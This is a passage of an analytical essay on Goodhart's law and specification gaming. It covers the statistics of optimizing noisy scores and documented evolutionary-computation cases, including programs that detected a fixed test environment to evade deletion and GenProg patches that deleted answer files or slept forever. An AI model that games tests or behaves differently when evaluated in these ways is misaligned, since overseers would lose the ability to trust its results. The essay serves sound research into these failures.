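Searches can also go wrong when no single loophole stands out, because every score contains some error. If a candidate's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and both follow a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the scores have a standard deviation of √2.

The highest of ten standard normal values averages 1.54, according to *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*. The highest of ten scores therefore averages 1.54 × √2, or about 2.18. Since quality and error vary equally, the winner's true quality and its error each average half of this, about 1.09. For the best of 1,000 candidates, the expected score is about 4.58, with 2.29 each from quality and error.

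The larger search finds a better candidate, but the winner's score also overstates its quality by more. If the makers could see true quality directly, the candidate they chose from 1,000 would have an average quality of 3.24.

Makers who know these distributions can halve each score to get a fair estimate of quality. This corrects their expectations but doesn't change which candidate wins. Repeating the evaluation, as the neuroevolution program did for its leading networks, doesn't help much either, because it reduces errors from luck but not an error built into the score, which recurs every time.

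### Heavy-tailed errors

The even split between quality and error depends on the normal distribution, in which extreme values are very rare. A high total is therefore much more likely to come from two fairly high values than from one enormous value. For example, a score of 4.58 is about 190 times as likely to come from a quality and an error of 2.29 each as from average quality and an error of 4.58.

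A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. For example, suppose quality is still normally distributed but the chance of an error larger than x is 1/x², for any x above 1. Among 1,000 candidates, the largest error is typically around 38, while hardly any candidate has a quality above 3. The search nearly always selects the candidate with the largest error, whatever its quality.

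| Candidates tried | Winner's expected quality, normal error | Winner's expected quality, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 0.08 |
| 100,000 | 3.10 | 0.008 |

With this kind of error, the larger search finds a worse winner. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version of the result. Let V be true quality, X the error and t a threshold that the score must reach. If V and X are independent and X has a sufficiently heavier tail than V, then

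E[V | V + X ≥ t] → E[V] as t → ∞

In other words, candidates that pass an extremely high threshold are on average no better than candidates picked at random. If the error has a light enough tail and quality has no upper limit, their expected quality instead rises without limit as the threshold rises.

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) also find that the outcome depends on the tail of the error distribution. They distinguish a weak version of the problem, in which further optimization is useless, from a strong version, in which it is harmful.

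It is unclear how often real scores have heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, networks that score a language model's answers during training in place of human ratings. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, which suggests that the errors were too. If the errors were also independent of quality, stronger optimization should have kept improving the answers, but earlier experiments by Leo Gao and colleagues found that true quality eventually fell.

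Kwa and colleagues suspect that independence is the faulty assumption. Suppose the score is exact for very good and very bad candidates but has large errors for mediocre ones. Then the highest scores go mostly to mediocre candidates, even if the errors are normally distributed. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) gives a formal theory that does not require independence.

### Goodhart's law and human designers

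These papers take their titles from the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. The popular version of *Goodhart's law* is that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial forms of the law.

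Regressional Goodhart is the selection of errors worked out above. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates it with a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. Manheim and Garrabrant say that nobody who optimizes an inexact measure can avoid it, including human designers. An engineer who builds ten prototypes and keeps the one with the best test result selects for errors just as an algorithm choosing among ten candidates does. But the algorithm can just as easily try a million candidates, and the engineer can look into why a prototype did so well.

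In extremal Goodhart, optimization leads to unusual cases in which the measure no longer tracks the goal. A wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was built for, so its highest readings no longer predict damage properly. Scores that omit expert knowledge fail in the same way. For example, if a program that a person would write produces output in order, it has usually sorted the list, but this is not true of all possible programs. Human designers run the same risk when they push a design beyond the range of their data. *Embedded Agency* warns that a measure can stop tracking the goal abruptly and with little sign beforehand.

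Causal Goodhart occurs when someone's action on a system changes the relationship between the measure and the goal. If planners fill a windy area with windmills, the windmills slow the wind and the original wind measurements no longer hold. A teacher who simply raises students' marks makes the marks useless as a measure of learning. Human designers are vulnerable to this, and a search can produce something similar if its candidates can tamper with the scoring, as when evolved programs deleted the files that held the correct answers.

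Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent with goals of its own. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) gives the example of colonial Hanoi, where the authorities paid a bounty for rat tails. Rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats to breed. An evolved circuit has no goals, so it cannot game a measure in this way, though a trained agent might. Human designers face the problem whenever they reward other people according to a measure.

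All four forms can therefore affect a human designer who optimizes a metric. The larger number of loopholes is a separate issue because it affects which solution a search finds first, even when the evaluation is pass or fail.

The Hanoi rat catchers also show that people can know the purpose of a measure and still exploit it. They presumably understood that the authorities wanted fewer rats, but the bounty paid them for tails. A designer who is paid only for a test result has a similar incentive. Designers avoid loopholes when they also want the artifact to work and they understand it well enough to recognize an undeserved high score.

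## What do the documented cases from evolutionary computation show?

For years, researchers in evolutionary computation shared stories about loopholes by word of mouth. Lehman and colleagues asked for these stories on the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions, and invited the researchers behind the ones they selected to be co-authors. Their "greatest hits" collection contains 32 anecdotes from the work of more than 50 researchers, with the oldest dating from the early 1990s.

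The anecdotes fall into four categories. In the first, "misspecified fitness functions", the fitness function measures something other than what the researcher wanted. In the second, "unintended debugging", candidates score well by exploiting an error in the software or hardware. The third covers results that exceeded the researchers' expectations, and the fourth covers results that resemble living things, such as small programs that became parasites by using their neighbours' code to copy themselves. The categories are kinds of surprise rather than kinds of failure, and many of the anecdotes describe successes.

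### Falling creatures and a giant lens

In 1994 Karl Sims published a system that evolved the bodies and controlling networks of simulated creatures together. The creatures were made of connected blocks. To get them to walk, Sims scored each one by its average speed along the ground over ten simulated seconds. Tall, rigid creatures evolved that fell over instead of walking, and some added a somersault to travel further.

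A pole that falls over without slipping moves its centre sideways by half its height. Each increase in height therefore raises the score a little, whereas a leg probably adds nothing until several joints move in coordination. Sims stopped creatures from scoring by falling over by letting each one settle before he began measuring its movement.

Peter Krcah later bred creatures to jump and scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Typical creatures were about 15 cm tall and jumped about 7 cm, but some runs produced tall towers that never moved. Krcah then changed the score to the greatest height reached by the block that started closest to the ground, so that a motionless tower would score nothing.

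Some creatures now scored nearly ten times as well. Krcah watched them and saw that each was a few large blocks on top of a long, thin pole. The creature kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot high into the air. A longer pole could swing its foot higher, so the new score still rewarded height instead of jumping.

Christian Gagné and colleagues evolved designs for a system of lenses. Another optimization method had found two families of designs that seemed likely to be optimal, but the best evolved design was twice as good. It met the formal specification, but one lens was more than 20 metres thick, which a human lens designer would probably have avoided without a written rule.

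All three cases are specification exploitation, and none of them involved a change of conditions.

### Errors in simulated physics

William Punch worked with physicists who wanted to find new low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, similar to the hollow molecules called buckyballs. The search scored arrangements using the physicists' own well-tested model of the forces between atoms. It put all the atoms at a single point, which gave a very low energy because the model did not rule it out. The physicists corrected the model, but the next result broke a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration. This is an example of extremal Goodhart, since the search reached arrangements so unusual that the model no longer described real carbon.

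In 1997 Robert Feldt tried to evolve a controller for the brakes that bring aircraft to a stop when they land on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable, and the controller slows the aircraft by adjusting the pressure on two drums attached to the cable. A good controller stops the aircraft without putting too much stress on the cable, the aircraft or the pilot. Feldt expected good controllers to take many generations to evolve, but nearly perfect ones appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers.

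Feldt found no fault in the evolutionary algorithm and began to suspect the simulator. The controllers were producing forces too large for the simulator to store, so the values rolled over to zero. The program then recorded no stress and gave a perfect score. A number too large for its storage also destroyed the first Ariane 5. The error on the rocket was an accident, but in Feldt's simulator selection favoured the controllers that caused it.

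In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) count the exploitation of simulator errors as a failure of specification, because the task includes the environment and the makers were wrong about how it worked. They warn that a real traffic-control system could have similar software flaws. By their definition, Feldt's controllers exploited their specification. On a real carrier, though, the same controllers would have torn the aircraft apart and scored terribly, which would be a capability failure.

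Lehman and colleagues report several similar exploits:

| Task | Flaw | What evolved |
|---|---|---|
| Swim fast | The simulator made errors when calculating rapid motion | Creatures that twitched small body parts and shot through the water |
| Jump | The simulator mishandled some collisions | Creatures that knocked two of their own corners together and flew upwards |
| Move along the ground | The simulator used longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells | Tiny bodies that sank into the floor between steps and vibrated forward as the simulator pushed them out |
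| Win at five-in-a-row on an unlimited board | Opposing programs enlarged their boards to include any move | A player whose distant first move made its opponents run out of memory and crash |
| Walk around walls in a video game | The game engine had a little-known bug | Robots that wiggled up the walls and over them |

### Two ways to score in Q*bert

The Q*bert exploits come from *Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018), which tested a simple evolutionary algorithm on eight Atari games. In each generation, the algorithm made 798 noisy copies of a network with 1.7 million weights, ran each copy through one game, and combined the best 50 into the next network.

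In Q*bert, the player hops between cubes to change their colour while avoiding enemies. One evolved agent collected some points and then, instead of finishing the level, waited until an enemy was next to it and jumped off the edge. The enemy followed and died too. The agent lost a life, but the kill earned enough points for a new one, so it could do this repeatedly.

Lehman and colleagues instead report that a bug keeps the game from counting the jump as a lost life. Chrabaszcz and Hutter co-wrote both accounts, so details can evidently change even when the original researchers take part. The difference affects what the agent was exploiting, since earning extra lives with points may be an ordinary rule of the game rather than a bug.

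The other exploit clearly used a bug. The agent finished the first level and then hopped around, apparently at random. The platforms blinked and the score climbed to nearly a million, but the game did not move on to the next level. The previous record was about 24,000. The game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, did not know of the bug.

The exploit was unreliable. Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained three networks with the same settings and tested each one on 30 games. The average scores were 263,242, 16,673 and 5,137. The network with the highest average scored poorly in 22 games, so it must have averaged close to a million points in the other eight. The games differed only in a short random delay at the start, also present in training. Training scored each candidate on a single game, which may have allowed such an erratic network to be selected.

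Whether these exploits are failures depends on what the researchers wanted. As Krakovna and colleagues point out, a loophole is a good result for someone testing how well an algorithm can maximize a score. Shah and Krakovna, in *AGI safety course workbook*, use the enemy-baiting agent as a classification exercise. They classify a case by whether the training feedback was wrong and whether the system acts competently towards a goal. If the purpose was to play Q*bert as people do, both are true, and the case is specification exploitation.

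### The networks that ignored their food

A case from research on learning is closer to goal misgeneralization. In *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills*, Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune (2015) wanted to evolve networks that could learn new things without forgetting old ones. Each simulated organism encountered a series of items, half nutritious and half poisonous, and its network decided whether to eat each one. Eight inputs identified the item, and two more signalled a reward after nutritious food and a punishment after poison. The program chose the poisonous items again for each lifetime, so an organism could not inherit knowledge of which items were poisonous and had to learn it by eating them.

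During this work, some networks scored very well with almost no connections, although they ignored most of the inputs that identified the items. Lehman and colleagues explain that food and poison had always alternated, so a network could use its most recent reward to switch between eating and not eating, without learning anything about the items.

The score rewarded organisms for eating food and avoiding poison, as the researchers intended, and every reward was correct. By Shah and Krakovna's test, this rules out specification exploitation. The problem was that eating nutritious items and eating every second item earned the same score in every training environment, just as getting the coin and going right did in CoinRun.

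Randomizing the order distinguishes the two rules, because a network that only takes turns would then be right half the time on average. It would also score badly on the written measure, as an agent with a misgeneralized goal does.

But such a network would not competently pursue any goal once the order changed. Taking turns is a fixed reaction, and a network with hardly any connections is easier to describe as a device than as an agent. The failure would therefore be a capability failure, although it has the same cause as goal misgeneralization. The blog post *more examples of goal misgeneralization* stresses that any learning system can misgeneralize its goal, so the use of evolution does not itself rule out goal misgeneralization.

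This is a prediction, because Lehman and colleagues do not report testing the old networks on randomly ordered items. They say only that randomizing the order solved the problem. In the published experiment, each organism sees its four items in a new random order every day, and the networks that evolved did learn which items were safe.

Charles Ofria's self-copying programs also behaved differently when conditions changed. Ofria wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster, so the system measured every mutant in a separate test environment and deleted any that copied themselves faster than their parents did. The test always used the same inputs. Programs evolved that stopped copying when they received those inputs but copied quickly otherwise.

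When Ofria replaced the fixed inputs with the normal random ones, programs evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their copying. A program that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test. Ofria finally succeeded by comparing each program's speed with that of its ancestors in the normal environment. The earlier programs passed the test as written but defeated its purpose, so this is specification exploitation. This required no intent to deceive, because the test deleted the fast copiers it detected and left the others to multiply.

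### Solutions that people had thought impossible

Evolutionary search has also produced welcome surprises. In the 1990s, professional designers told Peter Bentley that a computer could not invent even something as simple as a table. Bentley wrote fitness functions that rewarded designs for having a flat top, staying upright under a load, and being light enough to carry. Starting from random shapes, the search produced several workable tables, including one with four legs and one with a small, heavy base. One of the evolved tables was built and stayed in use for nearly two decades.

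Antoine Cully and colleagues wanted a six-legged robot that could keep walking after damage. They evolved a large collection of gaits in a simulator. For every combination of how much time each foot spent on the ground, the algorithm kept the fastest gait it found. The researchers thought it would be impossible to walk without any of the six feet ever touching the ground, but the algorithm found a gait in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. This gait met the literal requirement, much as Krcah's jumpers had, but here the researchers wanted variety. After real damage, the robot could try gaits from the collection and find a working one in under two minutes.

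In another case, Babak Hodjat used a platform called EC-Star to evolve rules for forwarding the right input signal, and some solutions seemed to contain too few rules to do the job. The experimenters tested one on every possible input, expecting to find an error in the scoring, but it was always correct. The solutions needed so few rules because they relied on the order in which the software evaluated them.

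Laura Grabowski and colleagues evolved digital organisms to follow a trail of nutrients. The organisms had no way of sensing where the trail ended, so the researchers expected even the best to take one step too far and lose a few points. One organism earned a perfect score by counting its steps and stopping at the end of the trail.

Both solutions were valid, but they depended on particular conditions. Hodjat's test covered every input but not every way of running the compact rules, which might give wrong answers in software that evaluated them in a different order. An organism that stops after a fixed number of steps would presumably stop too early on a longer trail.

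Evolution has also found ways around broken hardware. In one experiment, researchers disabled a robot's gripper so that it could not open or close, and evolution found a way for the robot to hit a box so that the gripper sprang open and held the box. In another, a bug disabled the main motor of a simulated arm. The arm still reached its targets by whipping its elbow around until the whole robot turned, though evolution took five times as long as usual. These results show that evolutionary search can adapt when it is run again under new conditions, but not whether a controller evolved for working hardware would have coped with the damage.

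### Counting the cases

Another widely used record is a list of specification gaming examples that Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at Google DeepMind, started in 2018 with 30 entries. By April 2020 it had around 60, according to Krakovna and colleagues. A copy titled *Specification Gaming Examples*, with entries up to 2021, has 62 cases, of which 27 (44%) involve evolution. A later copy, confusingly titled *Goal Misgeneralisation* and with entries up to 2023, has 69, of which 26 (38%) involve evolution. The list has since gained cases from newer language models, so the evolutionary share is probably lower now.

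These percentages do not measure how prone evolution is to finding loopholes, because they depend on which cases people happened to submit. The list is also not independent of the Lehman collection, which includes 17 of the 27 evolutionary cases in the older copy.

The two records sometimes differ on what counts as a loophole. Krakovna's list includes the robot that forced its gripper open and an evolved circuit that Lehman and colleagues place among the valid solutions. The food-and-poison networks appear in the older copy of the list but not the later one. Krakovna and colleagues say they have no objective way to separate undesirable exploits from welcome new solutions, which they see as two ends of a spectrum.

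We can't estimate from either record how often evolutionary algorithms exploit their scores. Researchers submitted their most surprising results and the organizers then chose among them, so a creature that simply learned to walk was unlikely to appear. Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying researchers to find out how common surprises are, though the answers would still depend on what people remembered and chose to report.

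Lehman and colleagues point out that papers usually describe the final, successful experiment and omit the failed attempts before it. Published research may therefore make loopholes look rarer than they are, while a collection of anecdotes makes them look more common, and nobody knows the size of either effect.

The Atari experiment gives a few examples of the ordinary results that a collection of surprises would leave out. Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained three networks on each of the eight games and report that evolution found bugs in only one game. Much of the time, the algorithm got stuck on mediocre strategies. In Seaquest, a submarine game, most runs produced an agent that dived to the bottom, fired left and right, and soon died from lack of oxygen. In Enduro, most runs produced a car that stayed in the middle of the road and bounced off its rivals.

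The anecdotes are better evidence that loopholes can be hard to close. One correction was enough for Sims's falling creatures and the food-and-poison networks, but in the cases of Krcah's jumpers, the carbon atoms and Ofria's self-copying programs, the next round of evolution produced another way around what the researchers intended.

### The missing human designers

The largest gap in these cases, as a comparison between search and design, is that none of the failures is paired with a human designer's attempt to maximize the same score. The light-seeking robots' evolved solution was compared with a hand-designed one, but it was not a failure. The 20-metre lens was compared with the results of another optimization method. An engineer asked for a walking machine would surely not deliver a pole that falls over, but an engineer paid only for average speed might.

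Lehman and colleagues warn that people tend to overestimate how predictable a result was once they know it, so these loopholes may seem easier for a designer to foresee than they were. Sims, for example, understood the simulated creatures well and still did not expect them to fall over.

People also designed the parts that failed. They wrote the scoring rules, the force calculation and the model of carbon, and could explain how each one worked. The evolved candidates were usually still in the conditions in which the search had selected them. In the carbon and aircraft cases, the human-made evaluation was being used outside the conditions it was designed for, because the search had produced atoms and forces that the evaluation's designers never expected.

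## What happened when evolved hardware met new conditions?

Few of the anecdotes about simulated creatures include measurements taken after conditions changed. Evolved electronics is better documented, because a researcher can warm a circuit, cool it or load it onto different silicon and measure the output. The best-known case is a circuit that Adrian Thompson described in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*. Thompson's measurements show a milder failure than the popular version of the story, in which the circuit did not work at all on any silicon except the exact piece where it had evolved.

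### Thompson's tone discriminator

The circuit had to distinguish square-wave tones of 1 kHz and 10 kHz by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. Thompson used a field-programmable gate array, a chip with cells and connections that software can reconfigure. The evolved circuits could use only a 10 × 10 corner of the chip's 64 × 64 cells. Each cell computed a simple logic function of signals from its neighbours. A string of 1,800 bits, 18 per cell, specified a complete circuit.

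The task would be trivial with a clock to time the waves, but Thompson provided no clock or components outside the chip. A signal crosses a cell in a few nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a millisecond. Many people thought 100 cells could not do the job.

The population was 50 random strings. In each generation, the program copied the best string unchanged and bred the other 49 from parents chosen by rank, combining two parents 70% of the time and altering 2.7 bits on average. It then loaded each string onto the real chip and played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order. An integrator added up the output voltage over each burst *t* to give a reading i_t. Apart from a constant factor, the score was

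fitness = | k₁ Σ i_t (1 kHz bursts) − k₂ Σ i_t (10 kHz bursts) |

A circuit therefore scored well if its average output differed greatly between the tones, whichever tone produced the higher output. Thompson set the nearly equal constants k₁ and k₂ so that a circuit that merely copied its input would score zero. Without this adjustment, small measurement effects had rewarded copying, and evolution could not improve on circuits that did it.

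The best of the first 50 circuits produced a constant 5 volts. After 220 generations, the best circuit mostly copied its input. The last unwanted spikes disappeared around generation 4,100, and Thompson stopped at generation 5,000, after two to three weeks.

To find out which cells mattered, Thompson fixed their outputs at constant values and kept each change that did no harm. He put the number of working cells at 32. Some of the cells whose outputs could not be fixed without harm had no wired path by which they could affect the circuit's output. They may have affected it through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling with their neighbours.

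Holding the top-left cells at a constant value had only a small effect, such as occasional stray pulses or a short delay when the tone changed. Doing the same to one in the bottom right severely degraded the circuit, even though its computed output went nowhere. The claim that disconnecting these cells stopped the circuit is another exaggeration.

### Heat, cold and another patch of silicon

During evolution, the chip's case stayed within 5 °C of 31.2 °C. Thompson later heated it with a 60-watt light bulb and cooled it by opening the laboratory windows on a breezy evening.

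| Case temperature | Output for the 1 kHz tone | Output for the 10 kHz tone |
|---|---|---|
| 23.5 °C | 0 V with brief pulses to 5 V | Steady 5 V |
| 31.2 °C | Steady 0 V | Steady 5 V |
| 43.0 °C | Steady 0 V | 5 V with brief pulses to 0 V |

The circuit's output at other frequencies shows why this happened. At 31.2 °C, the output stayed low for inputs below 1.6 kHz, stayed high for inputs above 4.5 kHz, and switched between low and high for those in between. Heating the circuit moved this middle band to higher frequencies, and cooling moved it to lower ones, until it reached one of the test tones. The circuit had no time reference except the electrical properties of its own components, which vary with temperature.

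The circuit worked perfectly over the 10 °C range in which it had evolved, and Thompson thought that "no more could reasonably be expected of it". Above that range, the frequency needed for a steady high output drifted gradually, but by 43.0 °C, less than 7 °C beyond the range, it had more than doubled.

Thompson also asked whether the circuit "would no longer work" on another chip of the same type, since it seemed to depend on fine details of the silicon. This question may have helped start the popular story. He then tested the final population on a different region of the same chip. The circuit that had been the best lost about 7% of its fitness, but another member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score. Another 100 generations of evolution restored perfect performance. When Thompson moved this new population back to the original region, its best circuit also lost fitness,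 but another member worked perfectly.

Later tests did use a different chip, and the circuit's performance was worse there too, but it did not simply stop working.

Digital circuits usually work normally as they warm up, then fail abruptly near their thermal limit. Their designers make every signal settle fully to high or low before the next step uses it, so a modest change in speed from heating makes no difference until some signal no longer settles in time. Thompson's circuit had no such margin between steps, so any change in speed affected its output. Its gradual drift gives some warning of trouble, but the temperature change from an open window would probably not have affected a clocked design at all.

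### What analysis could explain

During evolution, the circuit's waveforms looked absurd by the standards of digital design, and for some time researchers could only speculate about how it worked. They eventually explained much of it by probing the chip, simulating the circuit and rebuilding it from separate components.

The evolved circuit's output changed only when the input wave fell from high to low. The high half of each wave lasts 500 microseconds for the slower tone and 50 for the faster one. Within 20 nanoseconds of the input going high, the circuit's main feedback loops stopped changing, and they stayed fixed until the input went low again. Yet within 200 nanoseconds of the input going low, the output had taken the right value for the length of the pulse that had just ended.

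The circuit had to keep some trace of the input pulse's length while every gate was inactive. Power measurements and a detector for signals too brief to observe directly both confirmed that the gates were inactive. Neither a simulation of the circuit nor a rebuilt version could distinguish the tones, so the timing evidently relied on some property of the original chip that both lacked. In *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, Bird and Layzell suggest that this property was parasitic capacitance, the unintended storage of small amounts of charge.

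The trace altered the first oscillations in one part of the circuit after the input fell, and two other parts turned the difference into a steady output. The signal delays between these parts were critical, and the unconnected cells beside the signal paths apparently fine-tuned them.

Circuits with feedback can run normally for a long time and then suddenly change their behaviour, and a five-second fitness test cannot rule that out. Even this partial explanation showed that such a change was very unlikely here, because the high half of every wave reset the loops. Flint expects people to get this kind of assurance beyond testing from understanding an artifact, though here it came after the search.

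### Circuits that used the laboratory

Other evolved circuits failed more abruptly. Layzell connected ten transistors through a board of programmable switches and tried to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a fixed rate. It had to run at 25 kHz without the capacitors that normally set the timing. Ten of 20 runs came within 1% of that frequency. Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30%.

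Some evolved oscillators stopped working when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. Reloading the circuits made them work again, whether or not the iron was plugged in, but only if the program set the switches in the original order. Bird and Layzell conclude that the circuits probably needed an initial electrical charge that only this order produced. In earlier experiments, some circuits had worked only with an oscilloscope attached, because they used it as a path to 0 volts.

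The best-known result of this project was a group of circuits that amplified radio waves from nearby computers instead of oscillating. Earlier trials had rewarded only oscillation, which transistors connected at random hardly ever produce, so evolution had nothing to start from. Layzell's fitness function therefore rewarded a strong output even if it was only noise. The circuits' signals were weak and changed frequency rapidly, but they scored well because the radio waves stayed stable enough during the two-millisecond test to pass as oscillation. The circuit board's tracks served as the aerial.

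The "radio" was a case of specification exploitation because it scored well under the original conditions without doing its job. The oscillator that depended on the soldering iron was a capability failure, since it did its job until conditions changed. Bird and Layzell do not report switching off the computers, which would presumably have removed the radio's signal.

*Evolving oscillators in silico* (1999) reports that oscillators evolved at Bell Labs closely approximated their target frequencies, but did so by aliasing a harmonic, a multiple of the target. Aliasing makes a fast signal look slower because the measurements are too far apart. For example, a 1,100 Hz wave measured 1,000 times a second gives the same readings as a 100 Hz wave. Layzell's oscillators could not score this way because a hardware converter measured their frequency. The Bell Labs oscillators also changed frequency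 with temperature and from one piece of silicon to another, which the researchers considered a drawback for conventional uses.

A hand-made circuit can have the same sensitivity. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, built an oscillator by connecting the cells of a modern chip in sequence, without a clock. On four chips of the same model in the same room, its frequency ranged from 9.365 to 9.912 MHz, a difference of nearly 6%. Much of the sensitivity in evolved circuits may therefore come from working without a clock, which conventional designers usually avoid but evolutionary search allowed.

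Whitley and colleagues also evolved an oscillator that reached the maximum score in a one-second test. In later repeated measurements, its frequency was sometimes as much as 100 Hz off target. The conditions had not changed, and the circuit had just happened to perform well during the second in which it was scored.

Evidence of this kind is scarce partly because the maker of Thompson's chip discontinued it. Later manufacturers kept their configuration formats secret, so researchers could not evolve the settings of such chips directly until outsiders decoded the format of a newer model.

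### The antenna for Space Technology 5

NASA's Space Technology 5 mission, which launched three satellites of about 25 kilograms each in March 2006, provides a more direct comparison with human design. Its managers had hired a contractor, who used conventional methods to design a quadrifilar helix antenna, which has four spiralling conductors. Linden, Hornby and colleagues evolved a different antenna for the mission. A program generated candidate designs made of bent wire, and a simulator calculated how well each sent and received signals.

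The satellites' planned orbit reached about 35,000 km above Earth at its highest point, so the antenna needed a strong signal at angles between 40° and 80° from its axis. The specification set no minimum signal closer to the axis. The first evolved antenna met these requirements and was being tested for flight when the orbit changed.

Carlisle, Webb and Slavin (2004) explain in *Space Technology 5* that the satellites could not get a shared launch to their original orbit in time, so NASA moved them to a smaller rocket that could only reach an orbit between 300 and 4,500 km high. The antennas now also had to work within 40° of the axis, with at least about a third the strength of an ideal antenna that radiates equally in all directions.

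Both existing antennas were weak along the axis, where the contractor's helix had a sharp dip in signal and the evolved antenna had no signal at all. The helix still had plenty of margin with NASA's largest dishes, partly because the satellites would be closer, but it would not perform acceptably with the 10-metre dish at McMurdo in Antarctica, the station with the best view of the new orbit. Linden and colleagues considered their own evolved antenna unacceptable for the revised mission.

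This is one of the few cases in which a designed and an evolved artifact faced the same change, and they failed in very similar ways. Each worked well in the directions that originally mattered but poorly in one that became important later. Zhou and colleagues had found the same pattern in a model of planned and evolved forests.

Evolutionary search let Linden and colleagues produce a new antenna in less than a month, but they first had to change the range of designs it covered. The original search had allowed only antennas with four identical arms, and the engineers knew that this symmetry makes the signal vanish along the axis, so changing the fitness function alone would not have fixed the problem. They switched to a single unbranched arm, rewrote the fitness function to include the new angles, and confirmed in a test chamber that the new antenna met the requirements.

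The evolved antennas also compared well with the contractor's helix antennas. On a mock-up of the satellite, Linden and colleagues measured 38% efficiency with two helix antennas, 80% with one of each type and 93% with two evolved ones. Hornby, Lohn and Linden report that the best antennas from two evolutionary algorithms both outperformed the contractor's design. These comparisons come from the people who evolved the antennas, but Carlisle and colleagues, who ran the mission, also describe the evolved antenna's signal as stronger and more uniform. The evolved antenna needed fewer parts and took about three person-months to design and build, compared with about five for the helix.

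The satellites carried both the helix and the evolved antennas. Carlisle and colleagues chose to redesign the evolved antennas because nobody had yet built the flight versions and the search could produce a new design quickly. The project left the helix unchanged, so the mission does not show how quickly a human designer could have adapted it.

### Logic gates and filters in extreme heat

NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory wanted electronics that could survive places such as the surface of Venus, where temperatures exceed 460 °C. A comparison in *Evolvable hardware solutions for extreme temperature electronics* (Stoica, Keymeulen and Zebulum, 2001) seems to favour evolution. The researchers simulated a conventional AND gate, which should give a high output only when both inputs are high. It failed at 320 °C, while a gate they had evolved for that temperature worked accurately.

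But 320 °C was a new condition only for the conventional gate. NASA Tech Briefs reported in 2004 that when JPL researchers evolved an AND gate for 27 °C and then raised the simulated temperature to 180 °C, its output deteriorated too. They got close to the correct behaviour again by evolving another gate at 180 °C. The two results are better evidence about the effect of the temperature each gate was made for than about the effect of whether a person or a search made it. Both results also come from simulations. Stoica, Zebulum and colleagues (2004) acknowledge that earlier work on evolutionary circuit design had never tested the resulting circuits in silicon.

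JPL did test other circuits on a real chip. In *High Temperature Experiments for Circuit Self-Recovery* (2004), Keymeulen, Zebulum and colleagues evolved three circuits at room temperature, heated the chip with a jet of hot air until the circuits worked badly, and then ran evolution again in the heat. A rectifier, which passes only half of each wave, recovered at 280 °C, and an amplifier recovered at 245 °C. The amplifier combined a conventional, human-designed component with evolved connections, so its original failure cannot be attributed to evolution alone.

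The third circuit, a filter meant to pass a 1 kHz tone and block a 10 kHz one, recovered only partly. At room temperature it amplified the lower tone by 3 decibels, but at 230 °C it weakened that tone by 12 decibels. Evolving the circuit further at that temperature brought the amplification back to 1 decibel. The filter's separation of the two tones fell from about 14 decibels to 4 in the heat, then rose to 7 after the further evolution.

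The computer that ran the evolutionary algorithm stayed at room temperature throughout. On a spacecraft, it might have to survive the same heat as the circuit it was repairing. Even with the computer at room temperature, evolution could no longer change the circuit above 280 °C, because the chip's switches stopped responding to their controls and behaved like fixed resistors.

Sensitivity to temperature can also be deliberate. *Polymorphic Electronics*, by Stoica, Zebulum and Keymeulen, describes a gate that acts as AND at 27 °C and as OR at 125 °C. When exactly one input is high, an AND gate's output is low and an OR gate's is high. If such a change happened by accident, the gate would give clear but wrong answers instead of the stray pulses that revealed the trouble in Thompson's circuit. Although a gate has no goal, this failure would resemble goal misgeneralization more closely than any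 of the failures above.

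## Do evolved programs hold up on tests they were not selected on?

Room temperature doesn't affect a program's answers, so its conditions change mainly when its inputs do. Researchers can therefore check an evolved program by running it on cases that were not used to select it. The most thorough checks come from automatic program repair, in which a search tries to fix faulty code. People have often fixed the same faults, so their fixes can be compared with those the search finds.

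### GenProg

GenProg is an evolutionary algorithm that repairs programs written in C. Smith, Barr and colleagues explain in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (2015) that the user supplies a faulty program and a set of tests. The tests the program already passes represent behaviour it should keep, and those it fails represent the fault. GenProg runs the tests, records which parts of the program execute during the failing ones, and makes its changes there.

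GenProg changes a program by deleting pieces of it or copying pieces from one place to another, without writing new code. This relies on the assumption that something the programmer got wrong in one place is probably right elsewhere. A set of such changes is called a patch. GenProg scores each patch by a weighted count of the tests that the patched program passes, then selects, combines and mutates patches over many generations. It stops when a patch passes every test or when time runs out.

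Lehman and colleagues describe three cases in which GenProg, an algorithm that evolves programs, exploited an evaluation that treated something missing as a success. In one, it made a faulty sorting program return an empty list. In another, the score compared a program's output with the correct output stored in text files, and one evolved program deleted those files. GenProg also evolved programs that slept forever, which kept them within a limit on processor use because a sleeping program computes nothing.

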